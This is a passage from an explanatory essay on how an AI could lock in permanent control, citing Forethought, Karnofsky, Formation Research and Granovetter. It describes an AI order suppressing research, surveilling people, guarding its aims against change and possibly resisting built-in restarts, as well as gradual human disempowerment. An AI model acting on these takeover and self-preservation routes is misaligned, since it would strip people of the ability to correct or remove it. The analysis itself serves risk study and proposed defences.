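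Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI would make such an order possible. Foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, technological and social change, and rebellion have all made past regimes unstable. An AI order could guard against each of them:

- It would have no foreign enemies if it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces.
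- Its rulers would not age. Computers can detect and correct copying errors, and copies kept in many places would survive any local disaster.
- It could slow or stop research that threatened to change its aims or strengthen its opponents.
- It could produce far more loyal AI systems than there were rebels, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them building powerful weapons or a rival power.

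They conclude that an institution like this could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions, but it would have to start with uncontested military and economic dominance. They claim only that this would be feasible, and do not estimate how likely it is.

AI control would be likely to last millions of years only if its risk of ending in any given year were very small. If that risk were 1%, AI control would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has been anywhere near this stable, so history doesn't directly support the claim that AI control could last that long. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed it among his argument's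 weakest points and called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy".

One objection is that an AI could copy its data perfectly and still change its aims. It would have to keep learning in order to deal with new situations, and its aims might be hard to separate from what it learned, as they seem to be in people. Forethought answers that the order could let several copies vote on each decision or restore an old copy to judge it. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a majority goes wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if the same experience changes all three in the same way, the vote won't help. The order could avoid new ideas altogether, but it would then be less able to cope with a danger it had never met.

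An AI system in control would face the alignment problem too. Whenever it built a more capable successor, it would have to make sure the successor shared its goals. If it didn't know how, it might refuse to improve, or it might lose power to the successor. Neither outcome would necessarily help people.

Rivalry could prevent a singleton from forming. If several AI systems each controlled part of the world, none could stop research everywhere or ignore foreign enemies. People could gain from this if the rivals still needed labour, because they might compete to offer better terms. If the rivals needed nobody, people would be exposed to their conflicts with nothing to bargain with. The rivals might also make peace at humanity's expense, as Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to do.

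Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, looks for ways to make digital rulers less stable. It notes that North Korea's regime has tried to preserve itself through each succession, but that each new leader still differed in personality, health and competence. An AI would have no such successions, so the group suggests creating an equivalent. Engineers could design a system to restart regularly with its earlier goals, wear out after a certain time, or accept random changes to its weights that made it worse at keeping control.

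All of this is theoretical, and the group says the method would suit systems of roughly human ability that could not redesign themselves. Random changes could also make the system worse at useful work. The larger problem is that somebody would have to build in the restart before the AI took power, and the AI would have to leave it in place. If the method worked, each restart would give resisters a moment to act, provided they knew when it was coming and still had the means to do so.

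### People who do not want to resist

In gradual disempowerment, there might be no resistance, because most people might see no reason to object. They could be healthy, well fed and entertained while AI systems ran the hospitals and paid everyone's income. Gruetzemacher counts it as a loss of control if people become so dependent on AI that they cannot collectively decide to switch it off, even if no machine would stop them.

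The success rates for nonviolent campaigns are of little help here because they leave out every country where people disliked their rulers but never organised.

Even widespread discontent might not lead to action. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in which each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. The first person would riot alone, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first riots, although the crowd's feelings have hardly changed. Giving up AI could work the same way. The first people to refuse AI doctors and payment systems would face the most hardship, and they would gain nothing if too few others followed.

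People could reasonably choose to leave most decisions to AI that served them well, and some would also say that contented people have nothing to resist. Carvalho accepts that AI might create great abundance and unprecedented freedom, although his essay is about the danger of oligarchy. But if people could not take back control of those decisions, as a patient can change surgeons, their comfort would depend on the AI continuing to treat them well after it had stopped needing them.

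Campaigners would find it hard to rally support for taking back control. They would have to ask neighbours to risk their medicine, heating and income for a power that many of them had never used. The younger ones might not know that people had ever run these services themselves.
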